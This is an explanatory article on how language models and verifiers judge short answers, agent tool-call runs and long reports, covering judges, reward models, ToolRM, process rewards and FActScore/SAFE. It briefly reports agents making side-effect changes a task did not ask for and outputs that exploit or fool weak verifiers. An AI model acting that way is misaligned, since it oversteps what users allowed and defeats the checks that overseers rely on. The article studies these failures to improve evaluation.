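# Self-evaluation of tool-using and long-form work by language models

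## How models check short answers, and what tool calls and long documents change

In language model research, self-evaluation means having a language model assess a language model's output. In the strict sense the model assesses its own output, while in the broad sense the assessor may be a different model. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction about feedback, which in the narrow sense belongs to one particular model or response and in the broad sense may come from other models, for instance in a debate. Evidence about one sense does not necessarily apply to the other, because a model checking its own work may still lack the knowledge whose absence caused the mistake.

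Developers use such assessments to compare models, choose among candidate answers, filter training data and provide the rewards used to train new models. People could make these assessments, but human marking is slow and costly, and markers disagree with one another (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*). A verifier is anything that decides whether an output is correct, and can be a language model, an ordinary computer program or a person.

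Most of the methods date from when models mainly answered short questions. Models now also write documents of many thousands of words and work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps and issue tool calls. A tool call is a request that a program carries out, such as a database query or a click on a web page. Three invented tasks show how much the checking changes.

- A factual question. A user asks in what year the Suez Canal opened, and the model answers "1869".
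- A booking. A user asks an agent to move a hotel reservation in Lisbon from 12 March to 14 March, in the same type of room and for at most €40 extra. The agent searches for rooms, calls the hotel's reservation system several times and replies that it has moved the booking.
- A research report. A city council wants to know whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The model returns 10,000 tokens (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, so this is roughly 7,500 English words) and cites forty sources.

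### Asking a model whether its answer is true

The simplest way to check a short answer is to ask the model whether it is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer trivia questions, arithmetic problems and coding exercises. In a second prompt, they gave the same model each question with its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "True". In the canal case, a model that gives "True" a probability of 0.92 is 92% confident that 1869 is correct.

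A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers it rates at 0.9 should be correct. Kadavath and colleagues measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten groups of equal size and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

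Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually sat near 0.5. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be close to the limit of what it can tell apart, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped a good deal on short answers but less on long ones, which were Python functions and worked solutions to school mathematics problems.

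One might think the second prompt unnecessary, because a language model already assigns a probability to everything it writes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

log p(answer | question) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token),

where each term depends on the question and the tokens before it. Every term is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to score lower whatever their quality. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, compared this score with a direct yes-or-no question on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. For Google's PaLM 2 the answer's own probability had an AUC of 0.40, which is worse than chance, and the direct question reached 0.74. For OpenAI's GPT-3 the direct question managed only 0.48. Asking a model about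 its answers evidently works for some models and fails for others, even on short text.

### Votes, judges and trained verifiers

Another approach compares a model's answers with each other instead of asking the model for an opinion. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem, allowing the reasoning to vary, and returned the most frequent final answer. They expected correct solutions to agree with each other more often than incorrect ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. Because the method counts identical answers, Wang and colleagues state that it applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set. They add that it could extend to open-ended text given a good measure of whether two texts agree.

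A judge is a language model prompted or trained to score, compare or criticise outputs. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judges, which score one output, from pairwise judges, which pick the better of two, and listwise judges, which assess several at once. In an early systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. They also noted that pairwise judging scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

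GPT-4 did much worse at judging correctness, which is a stricter standard than preference. Zheng and colleagues gave it ten mathematics questions, each with two answers presented in both orders. With the standard prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference, meaning a known correct answer for comparison, reduced it to 3. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. Twenty trials on a 2023 model prove little about today's judges, but they show how much a reference can help. When no reference exists, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that the judge uses to score the output.

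Developers can also train a verifier. A reward model is a model trained to give an output a score, and its scores serve either to select outputs or to train other models. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built GSM8K for this purpose and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a model briefly on the problems so that it could produce plausible solutions.
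2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled a solution correct if its final number was correct.
3. They trained a verifier on those labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right.
4. On new problems, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

Step 4 is best-of-N selection, with N = 100. It improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The method has two weaknesses. First, some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and the labels in step 2 count these as correct. Second, when Cobbe and colleagues raised N, performance improved up to about 400 candidates and then fell. They attribute the fall to the larger search finding wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

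Faulty reasoning with a lucky ending is the reason researchers separate outcome rewards from process rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives both as formulas. Write q for the question, a for the final answer and z₁, …, z_T for the steps in between. Then

R_outcome(q, a) = 1 if the verifier finds a correct, and 0 otherwise;

R_process = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t scores the work up to and including step t.

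An outcome reward takes little work to produce, but a score of zero doesn't show which step failed. A process reward does show this, but people or models must label the steps, and a badly specified process reward is easier for a model to exploit. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models by having each pick the best of 500 solutions, and found that training on step labels gave better results at every quantity of data. The paper warns that its mathematics problems probably exaggerate the weakness of checking only the final answer, because wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer is a particular problem there.

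All these verifiers make mistakes, so researchers test them against trusted labels, which is called meta-evaluation. *JudgeArena* (2026) aims to determine when, and for which kinds of instruction, a judge can stand in for human preferences. The standard test sets catalogued by You and colleagues include JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of responses labelled for correctness, and ProcessBench, which has 3,400 mathematical solutions marked at their earliest error. Both consist of fixed texts, so a good score is evidence that a verifier can judge what a text says, but much weaker evidence that it would notice a fact the text leaves out.

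### Why short answers suit these methods

You and colleagues write the usual arrangement as a function:

verdict = J(x, C)

Here x is the output being judged, C is the context supplied with it (the question, a rubric, a reference, some examples), and J is the judge. The judge can draw on x, C and what it learned in training, but it cannot look anything up. You et al. call this the fixed-context setting.

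For the canal question the setting is nearly ideal. The output x is "1869". The context C holds the question and perhaps the reference answer. A judge would have to see:

- the question;
- the answer;
- a reference, unless the judge already knows the date.

Short-answer tests select questions that have one stable answer. *SimpleQA*, the question set described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), includes a question only if it has a single indisputable answer that will not change over time and that a web page supports. Two people also had to arrive at the same answer independently. A question about a television character's partner had to name the season, because later seasons could change the answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has similar rules for its questions on memorised knowledge. Each question must ask for one atomic fact, have a short answer such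 as a name or a number, and include a date if the fact might change.

Each of these rules removes a difficulty from the test before any checking begins. The hotel booking has an answer that can change, which the rules exclude, and it also involves evidence outside the text. The bus report contains many facts, where the rules allow only one, and has no answer that everybody would accept.

### What goes missing when an agent acts

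For the booking, x can include the whole run record, not just the agent's closing message. The run record is the stored sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results, which papers usually call a trajectory or a trace. But the user cares about the final state, meaning the condition of the hotel's database and the user's card and inbox after the agent stops. The run record is sometimes poor evidence of that state.

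Suppose the reservation system replies "request accepted". In one case, the hotel's server then makes the change. In another, it drops the request ten seconds later, after the agent has finished. The two run records match word for word, so x and C are the same in both cases, and J has no basis for treating them differently. Whichever verdict it gives will be wrong for one of them. A more skilled J would not help, because the fact that distinguishes the cases is in neither x nor C. You et al. list the places where such facts are found: workspace files, database records, the state of a graphical interface, the results of running code, and live web pages.

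An agent can also complete the task but cause side effects. It may move the booking correctly and also add breakfast, or sign the user up for a loyalty scheme. A judge that checks only whether the new reservation exists will pass the run. In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using a simulated phone whose entire contents could be saved as structured data. They compared the contents before and after each run and counted any change that the task did not call for. Across nine agents, between 4.7% and 14.5% of runs contained at least one such change, and more capable agents did not always have lower rates. A judge that works from screenshots cannot reliably detect these changes, because many never appear on screen.

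Ordinary programs that check too little also miss them. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to archive certain files before deleting them. The checking program confirmed that the requested archives existed, so it could pass a run that had also created an archive the instructions forbade. The fix was to compare the complete final file system with the expected one. The starting state matters too. In the paper's case about permits, an agent that made no tool calls still earned a reward of 0.2 because a record that counted towards the score had been there from the start.

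Facts can also change between an agent's answer and the judge's check. A room that was free at 10:02 may be gone by 10:05, so a judge that looks the next morning could call a truthful statement false. *EverydayBench* (2026) measured this kind of drift. Its judge compares the claims in an agent's answer with the live version of the web pages that the agent cites. The researchers kept the agents' answers fixed and judged them again after 20 and 30 days, so any change in the scores came from changes to the web. The judge itself added little noise, with five passes over one set of 77 tasks giving scores between 85.5% and 86.3%. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) deals with the problem by storing each reference answer as a short program, which recomputes the right answer from live data when the judging happens. This works for a question such as which marketing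 campaign did best last week, but checking whether the Lisbon hotel had a room when the agent looked requires a log or snapshot from that time.

Errors made early in a run are also hard to see because, as *FALAT* (2026) describes, an early mistake can corrupt the state and many later steps can still look locally reasonable while carrying the fault forward. Suppose the user has two reservations in Lisbon and the agent picks the wrong one at its second step. The dates are valid, the price is within €40 and the confirmation arrives, all for the wrong reservation. Conventional software often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently, with the consequences visible only many steps later. A judge that scores each step separately may therefore find nothing wrong with eight steps out of nine. Scoring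 can also penalize an early error too heavily. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that when the criteria in a rubric depend on one another, a single early error loses the agent points repeatedly.

Finally, the agent may do everything right and still fail. The hotel may have no room on 14 March, or its site may require a login that the user never provided. Rosset and colleagues handle this with two scores. The process score is the number of rubric points earned divided by the number available, counting only the criteria that apply to the situation. The outcome score is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that stops at a login wall after finding the right page can have full marks for process and a "no" for outcome. Scoring the two separately means the judge needs evidence of what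 the site really offered, since an agent that gave up after one attempt may also report that the hotel was full. The judge may have trouble reaching the site too. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, also interfere with automated evaluation.

To judge the booking properly, a judge would have to see:

- the request, with its room type and its €40 limit;
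- every tool call and every result, with times;
- the reservation records before and after the run, including the old reservation;
- charges, emails and anything else the agent had the power to change;
- the rooms and prices that the hotel offered while the agent was working.

A typical run record contains the first two items and fragments of the others.

### What length adds

The whole text of the bus report can go into x, and a current model can read 10,000 tokens in one prompt. The report leaves no database to inspect. Part of the difficulty is therefore different, because some of the evidence is scattered throughout the text.

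A single P(True) for a long report would be close to meaningless, because nearly every long report makes enough claims that at least one is wrong. Suppose the report makes 200 factual claims, each with a 0.99 probability of being right. If the errors were independent, the chance of a report without any error would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The council needs to know what is wrong and whether it matters.

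The errors are also not independent. Suppose the second section of a report gives too low a price for an electric bus, and the total cost, the payback period and the recommendation all rest on that figure. Each later calculation may be arithmetically correct, and checking each claim by itself would find only one error in 200, but the recommendation would still be unsound. The agent that picked the wrong reservation made a similar error, but this one is harder to trace because a report seldom marks which of its sentences depend on which, whereas a run record lists its steps in order.

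Checking one passage at a time cannot reveal contradictions between passages. A report may say in its third section that a battery lasts eight years and in its seventh spread the cost over twelve, and both figures may have respectable sources. Two hundred claims make 19,900 pairs, too many to check with a separate prompt for each, so a judge has to notice the conflict while reading. Models may not read all parts of a long text equally well. Liang and colleagues cite research in which models answered inconsistently depending on where the relevant passage appeared.

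Omissions are harder to catch because they leave no trace in the text. If the report never mentions that the bus depot needs a new connection to the electricity grid, every sentence in it can be true and the council can still make an expensive mistake. A judge can catch this only if its training or C covers what a report on the subject should contain. A rubric helps if it includes the grid connection, but the omission will pass if the rubric leaves it out and the judge has no other information about it.

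Much of the remaining evidence is in the forty cited sources. A sentence with a citation looks the same whether or not the source supports it. You et al. give the medical examples of checking whether a dosage agrees with current prescribing information, or whether the literature cited in a text supports its scientific statement. A judge without those documents relies on what it remembers, and may mark down a valid point only because the point is new to it. Liang et al. similarly observe that even people have trouble finding some bugs in program code without running it.

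Most of the short-answer methods also rely on there being a single right answer, and a report doesn't have one. Two competent analysts could write for the same council, weigh air quality against cost differently, and reach opposite recommendations. A majority vote doesn't work because no two sampled reports are identical. An expert's reference report is one good answer among many, so a judge that scores by resemblance to it penalises every sensible departure. Ren and colleagues found a smaller version of this problem in one-sentence answers. When several of the sampled answers were true, the model's probability was split among them, which made the correct answers look doubtful.

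To judge the report properly, a judge would have to see:

- the council's request, and what the council will use the report for;
- the full text, read closely enough to connect passages that stand far apart;
- the cited sources, at the places where the report relies on them;
- important sources that the report does not cite;
- a standard for a good report that leaves room for more than one.

### Three views on the remedy

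Researchers who accept this list of difficulties still disagree about what to do. Some think better training can make J good enough for a judge to reach sound verdicts from the output and context it already receives. Others think developers should split the work into small checks, each about as simple as the question about the canal. A third group thinks a verifier must get evidence from outside the record before it reaches a verdict. An agentic judge, for example, uses its own tools to query the hotel's database or open the cited sources.

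## The view that better-trained judgment is enough

The case for better judgment is that many failures leave traces in the run record, and that judges make poor use of them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a task from Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that agents do by typing commands. The agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In one run, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the other, it interrupted the original query twice, copied the database, added indexes to the copy and took the output for comparison from there. Indexes can change the order of tied rows, and the query kept only the first 500 rows, so this comparison proved little about the real database. This run's new query failed the task's hidden test.

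The run record included all these steps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, reliably detected the flaw by reading the record, without running anything, but tended to describe it as minor. When it had to score both runs from 1 to 5, it gave them the same score in 88 of 100 trials, so the scores usually didn't reflect the flaw it had detected.

Reading a record also takes less work than inspecting the result directly. To inspect the Lisbon booking, a verifier needs access to the hotel's system or a faithful copy that somebody must build and reset between runs. A stored record can be scored again months later. The difference matters most in training, which may require hundreds of thousands of verdicts. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses no live environment. A model with 8 billion parameters simulates the tools, then reads the whole run record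 and gives it a reward of −1, 0 or 1.

Better reasoning helps even when the verifier gets no new evidence. *AgentV-RL* (2026) tested a mathematics verifier that follows a structured checking process. Without tools, the verifier did much better than the model it was built from, although running Python code improved the results further.

### Where labels for tool calls come from

To train a verifier, developers need examples whose correct verdict they already know. Such examples are easier to produce for tool calls than for most text, because a call has a fixed form: the name of a function and a set of named arguments. Suppose the Lisbon booking should begin with these two calls:

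- find_rooms(date = "14 March", room_type = "double")
- get_reservation(code = "LX482")

An ordinary program can compare the names and values in an agent's calls with this reference. Public datasets contain tens of thousands of requests with their correct calls. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses exact matching where it can, ignoring the order of arguments and harmless differences in data type. A language model judges the remaining cases, but it also receives the known correct call.

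The comparison can give partial credit. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents*, use this reward:

reward = max(0, 0.2 × format + 0.3 × names + 0.5 × arguments − 0.1 × surplus calls)

- Format is 1 if a program can parse the output as a list of calls. Otherwise the whole reward is 0.
- Names is the fraction of reference calls for which the agent called a function of the same name.
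- Arguments is the fraction of reference arguments with the correct value, averaged over the calls whose names matched. Each argument that the reference lacks reduces a call's share by a quarter.
- Surplus calls is the number of calls beyond the number in the reference.

If the correct action is to call no tool, the agent scores 1 for calling none and 0 otherwise. Under the all-or-nothing alternative, the agent scores 1 only if its calls match every reference call in name and all arguments.

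Suppose the agent searches for the wrong date, looks up the right reservation and also requests a weather forecast. It gets 0.2 for format and 0.3 for names. One of the two arguments in the search is right, and so is the only argument in the lookup, so the average for arguments is 0.75, which adds 0.375. The forecast request subtracts 0.1, for a total of 0.775. The table compares this with other outputs.

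| Agent's output | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both calls correct | 1.0 | 1 |
| Wrong date in the search, plus a weather forecast | 0.775 | 0 |
| Correct search, no lookup of the reservation | 0.85 | 0 |
| Correct calls that a program cannot parse | 0 | 0 |

Laskar and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its attempts, and their version compares several attempts at the same request. If every attempt gets 0, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Partial credit is useful because it can still separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. But someone has to choose the weights, and they can have odd effects. Leaving out half the required calls lowers the reward by only 0.15 here, because the argument score is averaged only over matched calls.

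Laskar and colleagues trained six models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three datasets and a mixture of them. Training the models on this reward did not clearly work better than the simpler method of training them to imitate the correct calls. Imitation was best in 15 of 18 comparisons on test examples from the dataset used in training. On other datasets, the reward-trained models did better in 29 of 54 comparisons, but their average lead over imitation was less than one percentage point.

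### Two reward models called ToolRM

An agent at work has no reference tool call to compare its own with. Developers therefore want verifiers that are trained on reference calls but can judge new calls without them. In 2025, two groups released reward models for this purpose, both named ToolRM.

Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM: Outcome Reward Models for Tool-Calling Large Language Models*, first built a test, FC-RewardBench. Each of its 1,500 items contains a request, a list of tools, a correct call and an incorrect one. The requests and correct calls come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling. The incorrect calls come from 25 models with between 0.5 and 685 billion parameters. In 650 items the error is a wrong argument value, for instance five players in a game that should have six, and in 403 it is the wrong function.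 The verifier must prefer the correct call, so guessing scores 50%. Large general models used as judges all scored above 80%, while most reward models trained on preferences about ordinary text did worse.

For training data, the researchers had 11 open-weight models answer requests from public datasets and kept only the answers that differed from the reference. They replaced function and argument names with random strings, so that the models could not simply repeat answers they had memorised. This gave 180,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect call. The reward model gives each call a score r, and training adjusts the model to raise the following probability across the pairs:

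P(correct call preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(correct) − r(incorrect)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It depends only on the difference between two scores, so the reward model learns to rank calls, and a score of 3 has no fixed meaning by itself.

The versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters beat every judge on FC-RewardBench. Even the version with 1.5 billion beat a general model about 80 times its size. Agarwal and colleagues then used the reward models to pick the best of 32 answers from a generator. This raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on five other benchmarks from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that Qwen3-32B reached with a single answer. Generators with 32 billion parameters or more gained much less. The reward models can also filter training data. A model trained on the 8,000 highest-scoring of 16,000 examples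 averaged 62.5%, against 61.0% for one trained on all of them.

However, selection by the largest reward model lowered the score of one 8-billion-parameter tool-calling model from 67.0% to 61.6% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which involve several exchanges with the user. With another generator, selection reduced total errors on single-turn tasks from 742 to 573, but cases of calling a tool when none was suitable rose from 185 to 210.

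The other ToolRM comes from Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), whose paper has appeared both as *ToolRM: Towards Agentic Tool-Use Reward Modeling* and as *One Model to Critique Them All*. They criticise FC-RewardBench for covering only single-turn tasks and for using wrong calls that a strong verifier can easily spot. The second criticism has some support, because 687 of the benchmark's 1,500 wrong calls came from a single model with 0.5 billion parameters.

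Their own test has 2,983 pairs, with wrong calls from seven strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For multi-turn tasks, the verifier compares all the calls the agent made in one turn with all the calls it should have made. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.2% overall but only 41.0% on the multi-turn part.

Li, Tu and colleagues trained verifiers that write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. The labels came from a rule that compares each response with the reference call. An earlier attempt to train a model to score one response at a time failed because the model learned to imitate the spread of scores in its training data instead of analysing the responses. Training on 30,000 pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 57.6% to 71.9% overall, and from 33.5% to 52.1% on multi-turn tasks. Models that already reasoned at length gained the most.

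A score of 52.1% is above chance. The judges saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would earn about 25%. Reward models that output a number had to rank each pair correctly only once, so their chance level was 50%. The best of them reached 61.2% on multi-turn tasks. The different chance levels mean the two scores can't be compared directly, but both leave many errors. The test did not include the reward models from Agarwal and colleagues, so it doesn't directly show how they would perform on harder wrong calls.

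### Scoring individual steps

Both ToolRM projects judge the calls made in a single turn. For a long run, developers may prefer a process reward that identifies the step where things went wrong. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers of this kind on 984 items from four existing tool-use benchmarks. Each item contains the history up to some step, a correct next action and an incorrect one.

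The incorrect actions came from offline and online sampling. In offline sampling, a model starts from the reference path, a known correct sequence of actions, and proposes the next action. A proposal that differs in substance from the reference action becomes the incorrect option. This isolates single mistakes but can't show how one mistake leads to another, so in online sampling an agent attempts the whole task freely. When it fails, a language model that has the reference solution identifies the first wrong step and writes a correction.

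Both methods can mislabel actions, so GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked every item. The researchers kept the items that all three accepted, discarded those that all three rejected, and had people check some of the rest. In a sample of 100 items, people agreed with the models' verdicts 96% of the time.

Guessing scores 50% on this test. Reward models trained for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, so their training hardly carried over to tool calls. General models from paid services averaged between 73% and 75%. The researchers also trained three specialised verifiers from Qwen3-4B. The first learned only to name the better action, the second also learned to copy a larger model's reasoning, and the third was trained by reinforcement learning. The third had the highest average of any model, at 78.6%.

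That average hides a weakness. The specialised verifiers trained on items from BFCL and the ToolSandbox benchmark, but none from the other two, GTA and ToolTalk. The averages of the published scores for each pair of benchmarks are below.

| Verifier | BFCL and ToolSandbox (used in training) | GTA and ToolTalk (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 34% | 65% |
| Trained to name the better action | 63% | 52% |
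| Trained to copy reasoning | 70% | 56% |
| Trained by reinforcement | 78% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 92% |

On unfamiliar benchmarks, the two verifiers trained by imitation did 20.4% and 13.6% worse, in relative terms, than the model they started from, while the one trained by reinforcement learning did 21.8% better. Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the verifiers patterns specific to the training benchmarks. Even the reinforcement-trained verifier did worse than the general models on unfamiliar material, although it is far cheaper to run. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had also helped to check the labels, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Both scored below 50% on the BFCL items, which is hard to reconcile with a unanimous check unless the three models had disagreed on many of those items.

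Verifiers this weak can make an agent's results worse. When the researchers had various models choose among eight candidates, those that had scored below 50% on the test often led to worse results than no selection at all.

### Turning probabilities into a ranking

Kwok and colleagues change how they read a verdict from an existing model, so their method needs no extra training. Earlier, *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained models to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a solution was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, much like P(True). Kwok and colleagues extend this idea to a 20-level scale and to whole run records.

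An ordinary judge reports the score it considers most probable. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, a judge gives run A a probability of 0.6 for a score of 5 and 0.4 for a score of 4. For run B the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. An ordinary judge would report 5 for both, a tie. The expected scores differ:

A: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6

B: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9

The full method averages such expected scores over repeated evaluations and over three criteria: whether the run met the requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs show signs of failure. It then rescales the averages from 0 to 1 and puts them into the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example, A's score becomes 0.9 and B's becomes 0.975, so the probability that B is better is 1 / (1 + e^−0.075), or about 52%. Because the scores differ by at most 1, the probability in any single comparison can't exceed about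 73%.

Comparing every pair of candidates would be expensive, so the method runs a shortened tournament:

1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, which offsets any preference the model has for one position.
2. Pick the few candidates with the best average results.
3. Compare all the other candidates with these leaders, and the leaders with each other.
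4. Return the candidate with the highest average preference over all its comparisons.

On 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, a single run succeeded 52.6% of the time. With 20 candidate runs per task, a tournament with five leaders chose a successful run 66.3% of the time, using 6,609 comparisons. Comparing all pairs raised the rate to 67.4% but took 13,111 comparisons.

The new scoring also helped with the slow database query, though less than the absence of ties might suggest. On the 20-level scale, it ranked the correct run higher in 77 of 100 trials and the faulty run higher in 23. The ordinary judge never ranked the faulty run higher, but it gave 88 ties. If those ties were settled by coin toss, it would pick the correct run in about 56 trials.

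On three benchmarks for agents, the method improved on the average candidate by two to three percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, choosing one of five runs per task raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it achieved about a quarter.

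Many companies do not release the token probabilities that the method requires, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair of runs and then had Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and supply the probabilities. With one evaluation per pair, this approach was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores.

More evaluations reduce random variation but not errors that the model makes every time. Kwok and colleagues point out that a finer scale doesn't add any information about the run either. If the hotel dropped the request without notice, a model scoring on twenty levels would be judging the same incomplete record as one scoring on five.

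### When there is more than one right path

The trained verifiers depend on someone knowing a correct call in advance. Many real tasks can be completed with several different sequences of calls, but the reference contains only one. Suppose the reference for the Lisbon booking is a single call that changes the reservation, with three arguments: the reservation code, the new date and the room type. One agent makes this call with the wrong date. Another cancels the old reservation free of charge and books the same type of room for 14 March, within the €40 limit.

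Under the graded reward, the agent with the wrong date gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. The agent that did what the user wanted gets 0.2 for format and loses 0.1 for its extra call, so it gets 0.1. The all-or-nothing reward gives both agents 0. The rule that Li, Tu and colleagues use for their training labels would also give the successful agent 0, because it made two calls where the reference has one.

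Some training setups prevent the agent from taking an alternative to the reference path. In *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, the simulated tools return a prepared result for the reference call and an error message for an incorrect one. Li, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the reference path may not be the only valid one, and use their three-model check partly to catch actions wrongly labelled as mistakes. That check can remove bad labels from a test, but it can't supply references for tasks that have none.

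A looser comparison creates other problems. *ParaAgent* (2026) gives credit for using the tools in a reference set and notes that this doesn't measure whether the agent made unnecessary calls or completed the task. For tasks without a reference set, its reward comes entirely from a language model that reads the request, the visible tool results and the final answer, so any misreading directly affects the agent's training.

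## The view that the work should be split into small checks

A judge that can't tell whether a 10,000-token report is correct may still be able to check one sentence from it. If the bus report says that a replacement battery costs €90,000 and the judge has the manufacturer's price list, the judge only has to compare two numbers. If the price is wrong, the council also learns which sentence to correct, which it wouldn't learn from a score of 6 out of 10 for the whole report.

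When a larger unit of work is partly correct, a single verdict of true or false also has to either accept its errors or reject its correct parts. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 separate facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT. About 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not.

### FActScore and SAFE

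Min and colleagues therefore scored atomic claims, meaning single statements taken from a longer text that a checker can examine separately. Their measure is

FActScore = (atomic claims that the source supports) / (all atomic claims in the text),

averaged over the texts that a model writes, leaving out cases where it declines to answer. The formula makes three assumptions. Whether the source supports a claim must be beyond debate, every claim must matter equally, and the source must not contradict or repeat itself. *FactReasoner* (2025) notes that later measures built on this formula keep the last assumption. Min and colleagues chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because they fit the assumptions reasonably well. The bus report fits them badly. Analysts dispute payback periods, the price of a bus matters more than the year in which the depot opened, and trade publications contradict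 each other.

Human annotators checked model-written biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. These scores describe models from 2022 and 2023 and are now only of historical interest, but the method has outlasted them. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues automated the work. One model split the text into claims, a search program retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and another model judged whether the passages supported each claim.

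The best automated version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, but that average is weak evidence about accuracy on single claims. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a checker built on a small LLaMA model, but it overestimated the total because most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support. The LLaMA checker made mistakes in both directions, and they largely cancelled out. Labelling claims at random would have given an estimate of 50%, within nine points of the truth for two of the three systems. An accurate average may be enough for ranking models, but the council needs to know about particular sentences.

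FActScore also favours short texts, because a model can raise its score by saying less. In 2024, *Long-form factuality in large language models* introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which looks up each claim with Google Search and adds a term for how much the text contains. Let S be the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones. Then

precision P = S / (S + N);

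recall R_K = min(S / K, 1);

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0.

K is the number of supported claims that a reader would want. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that K is needed because nobody can usually list every claim an ideal answer would contain. If K is 200, a bus report with 190 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision and a recall of 0.95, so its F1@200 is also 0.95. A report with 50 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, so its F1@200 is 0.40.

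In an older study, SAFE agreed with paid annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims, and it was right in 76 of 100 disagreements that the researchers examined. It cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

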